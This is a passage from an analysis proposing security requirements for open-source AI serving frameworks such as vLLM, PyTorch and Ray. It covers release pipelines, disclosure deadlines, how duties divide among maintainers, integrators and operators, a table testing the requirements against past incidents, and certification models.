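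| Single source: the official installation command must fetch each package from one named index | torchtriton | Offer a higher version on another index; the installer must ignore it | Little | Inferred |
| Full inventory: the SBOM must include bundled libraries and source code copied from other projects | Phantom dependencies and ShadowMQ | Choose libraries and files from the release and look them up | Mostly labour at the start | OpenSSF, for an SBOM; copied code inferred |

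PyTorch's published rules already cover much of what a protected pipeline needs. Release builds run on machines that exist only for that build, and they don't use the cache that speeds up ordinary tests. The maintainers acknowledge that this makes release builds much slower. They also keep PyPI credentials out of the repository's storage, so someone has to publish each release by hand.

The manual step would have hindered LiteLLM's October attackers, who could do everything they needed with GitHub tokens. But one person with the PyPI credentials could still publish alone. Similarly, PyTorch uses a merge bot to check that the right people have reviewed a code change, but repository administrators also have permission to merge. Full two-person approval requires a second person whose decision an administrator can't override.

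OpenSSF requires approval by someone other than the author only at its highest level, which is for projects with many regular users. This is sensible because many small projects have only one maintainer.

### Keeping the framework secure

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Test | Cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous fuzzing: the project must fuzz all code that reads outside files and messages, and test overlapping requests before each release | Memory corruption and mixed-up answers | Put an old bug back into a private copy and see if the fuzzer finds it | GPU time, and people to sort the results | Inferred |
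| Disclosure deadlines: the project must answer a report within 7 days and publish a fix or workaround within 90 | Reports that go unanswered | Check the dates of past reports and fixes | Someone must always be available | OpenSSF, for a response timeframe; the numbers are illustrative |
| Supported versions: the project must state which versions get security fixes and until when, and remove components it will not fix | Known flaws in old components | Check recent fixes in every supported version | Developers copy fixes into old versions | OpenSSF; removal inferred |
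| Published assumptions: the project must list the files, ports and caches it trusts, and what could happen if that trust is misplaced | Disputes over intended behaviour | Follow the document exactly, then attack the result | Writing, and updates with each new feature | vLLM, PyTorch and Ray |

vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* page names a team of four people and sets out how they handle a report, but it gives no deadline. vLLM's security policy divides flaws by severity. The team fixes critical and high-severity flaws in private, but fixes the rest in public. Attackers may therefore be able to read a public fix for up to two weeks before users can install it in a normal release. Most crashes fall into this category. The policy argues that openness speeds up review and adoption, which may be a fair exchange for minor flaws.

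SGLang shows why a deadline matters. When CERT/CC published six flaws in SGLang in July, no patch existed, and CERT/CC had tried and failed to coordinate with the maintainers. One flaw could let a stranger copy a model's weights from a server with no API key. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle, but the option to use it between processes was still on by default.

A project can also decide that a flaw is not worth fixing. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* records that vLLM's developers chose not to repair their old engine because the fix was invasive and few people were likely to need it. That was a reasonable use of their time, but removing the engine would have protected the people who still enabled it.

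All three projects publish their security assumptions, and some are alarming. For example, vLLM trusts its cache folders without checking their contents, so anyone who can write to them may be able to run code. Operators need to know this, but a standard should not let a project excuse an unsafe default by describing it. Otherwise, the requirement to publish assumptions would weaken every other requirement.

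### Dividing the duties

Ray's guide assigns security duties to the developers who write programs for Ray and the platform providers who run the machines, but not to Ray's maintainers. Only the maintainers can change Ray's defaults for everyone, so a standard should make them responsible for those defaults.

Moving a duty further along the chain can also make it harder to carry out. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* discusses a flaw that let users make vLLM contact private services. It argues against leaving the problem to the orchestrator, the program that manages several vLLM servers, because the orchestrator can't easily distinguish vLLM's own requests from those an attacker caused. In general, maintainers should handle whatever requires knowledge of the code. Integrators can handle how components fit together, and operators can handle the network, accounts and updates. Red Hat, as an integrator,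 isolates Ray clusters' networks by default in its OpenShift AI product, so customers don't each have to work out the rules.

#### A model on two machines

Suppose a town council wants to run the larger Apertus model on two machines, each with two 80-gigabyte GPUs. Its 140 gigabytes of weights take up 35 gigabytes on each GPU, which leaves room for the cache. A software firm sets up vLLM and sells the council a chatbot for residents. The developers of vLLM and PyTorch are the maintainers, the firm is the integrator and the council is the operator.

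| Task | Maintainers | Software firm | Council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install vLLM | Publish attested files and a full SBOM | Verify and pin every file; supply an SBOM for the chatbot | Install only the firm's approved version |
| Load Apertus | Refuse code by default | Choose safetensors, record the hashes and review the settings | Approve any exception in writing |
| Connect the machines | Keep ports local by default; provide authentication | Set the addresses, keys and firewall rules | Keep the network private and replace keys when staff leave |
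| Answer residents | Enforce limits; keep users apart | Expose only the chat route; assign salts | Manage accounts and keep logs on another machine |
| Fix a flaw | Publish a fix and say who is affected | Test the fix and deliver it | Install it by an agreed date |

The firm must currently do some of the vLLM maintainers' work. It has to put a reverse proxy, a program that filters requests, in front of vLLM to block the routes that don't check the API key. It also needs a firewall for the ports that PyTorch opens on every interface. If the machines communicate through Ray, the firm should list the credentials that must not be copied between them.

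To test the result, the firm can connect a third machine to the council's ordinary network and try every port on both servers. Only the proxy should respond. The firm should repeat the test after each upgrade, since a new feature may open another port.

When vLLM's developers find a serious flaw, they may privately warn selected organisations a few days before releasing the fix. To qualify, an organisation needs a substantial deployment, an established security team or a record of contributing to vLLM. The firm might qualify, but the council probably wouldn't. If the council sets up vLLM without a firm, it also has to do the work in both columns.

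### Testing the requirements against past incidents

The next table assumes that everyone responsible had met the requirements in full. "Limits" means that an attack could still have succeeded but would have done less damage or affected fewer people.

| Incident | Loading | Running | Release | Upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TorchScript flaw in PyTorch | Prevents | Limits | No difference | No difference |
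| Keras and NeMo settings files | Prevents | Limits | No difference | No difference |
| PyTorch checkpoint overflow | No difference | Limits | No difference | Might prevent |
| ShadowMQ and LMCache | No difference | Prevents | Limits | Limits |
| Attacks on open Ray clusters | No difference | Prevents | No difference | No difference |
| Ray browser flaw | No difference | Prevents | No difference | No difference |
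| Triton takeover | No difference | Prevents | No difference | No difference |
| vLLM video takeover | No difference | Limits | No difference | Might prevent |
| vLLM image memory flaw | No difference | Prevents | No difference | No difference |
| Corrupted answers in the GRIEF tests | No difference | Might prevent | No difference | Might prevent |
| torchtriton | No difference | No difference | Prevents | No difference |
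| PyTorch build machines | No difference | No difference | Prevents | No difference |
| Ultralytics | No difference | No difference | Prevents | No difference |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No difference | Limits | Prevents | No difference |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No difference | Limits | Prevents | No difference |

Twelve of the 15 incidents would have been prevented by at least one group of requirements. This is weaker evidence for the requirements than it seems, because many of them come from these same incidents. Attackers might also have adapted, for example by learning the name of Triton's internal memory without an error message that revealed it.

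Some entries depend on thorough testing. vLLM's image flaw affected only one family of models, so a tester who tried a different family would have missed it. The entry for LiteLLM in October depends on the GitHub owner's account being unable to switch off the second approval, which it could do at the time.

The safer default would have protected the open Ray clusters, where published warnings had already failed. Upkeep looks weak in the table partly because flaws that a fuzzer catches before release never become incidents.

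### Objections to a standard

Volunteers may not have time for any of this, though the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* reports that dozens of open-source projects reached OpenSSF's baseline during a 2026 event and published their first formal threat models. OpenSSF projects can also use a commercial supply-chain tool for free, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones*. But the baseline includes easy tasks such as publishing a licence, while continuous fuzzing needs GPUs and people who understand the results.

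If maintainers don't do this work, each integrator has to do its own checks. If maintainers needed 100 working days to meet the standard and saved each of 1,000 integrators one day of checks, the net saving would be 900 days. But the maintainers would be doing the work for the integrators' benefit, so companies that sell products built on vLLM should contribute staff or money, and a hobby project should be able to declare a lower level without anyone calling it a failure.

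Detailed rules may also become outdated. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told SC Media that static baselines "may lull projects into a false sense of safety". A rule that names one PyTorch option carries this risk because the option may change or prove faulty. A rule that loading must not run code can stay the same while testers add new files to the test set.

OpenSSF deals with change by dating each version of its baseline and asking projects to state which one they meet. Its badge site marked new criteria from the February 2026 version as "future" and began enforcing them on 1 June, which gave projects more than three months to prepare. A standard would need a faster way to respond to an urgent new attack, such as an immediate addition to the tests.

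The objection that certification rewards paperwork is harder to answer. LiteLLM announced its updated SOC 2 report while the key that led to the October attack was still public. An assessor who read SGLang's March repair might also have approved it, because it described a filter against the right kind of attack. A test that tried unfamiliar functions would have been more likely to expose the weakness.

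Most of the proposed tests therefore examine a running framework or a trial release, and outsiders could repeat many of them. Developers could still write code that passes only the known tests, so testers should keep some test files secret and replace them regularly. Disclosure deadlines and version policies will always need some paperwork.

### Self-declaration, levels and certification

Under a self-declared baseline, maintainers answer the questions themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System*, invites any open-source project to start on OpenSSF's badge website. Self-declaration takes little enough work for a small project, and maintainers can update their answers with every release. But they may misunderstand a question or answer too generously, and users have to trust them unless the evidence is public.

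Graded levels change how much a project must do but don't change who checks it. OpenSSF has 24 requirements at its first level, 43 at the second and 64 at the third, counting those from lower levels. A framework standard could start with safe loading, local-only ports, a private way to report flaws and published assumptions. The next level could add authentication, resource limits, attestations and deadlines. PyTorch and vLLM have enough users to justify the highest level, which would require two-person approval, tests of user isolation, a full inventory and continuous fuzzing.

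However, a single level can hide a project's strengths and gaps. A project with excellent release practices would stay at the lowest level if it had an open management port. Another might reach the middle level but lack a protection that a hospital needs. Publishing each test result alongside the level would solve this.

Third-party certification gives users more reason to trust the result, and an outside tester may notice problems the developers missed. ETSI's baseline for AI systems recommends independent security testers. But certification is slow, and a certificate for vLLM could be out of date by the time it was issued. Certifying only one version would also give operators a reason to stay on it and miss security fixes.

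Automation could make outside checks more practical. In January, ETSI (2026) announced a method for assessing AI systems continuously and automatically, arguing that audits at a single point in time were no longer enough. Students at Harvard Extension School have built a program that automates much of the assessment against OpenSSF's baseline, according to OpenSSF (2026). A similar program could run the loading and network tests on every framework release and publish the results.

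For most frameworks, self-declared levels backed by such public tests look like the best value. Third-party certification makes more sense for a product that a company sells to hospitals or governments, since the company can pay for it and the certificate can cover the actual configuration. An outside assessor could also review a widely used framework's release process once a year, because that process changes less often than the code.
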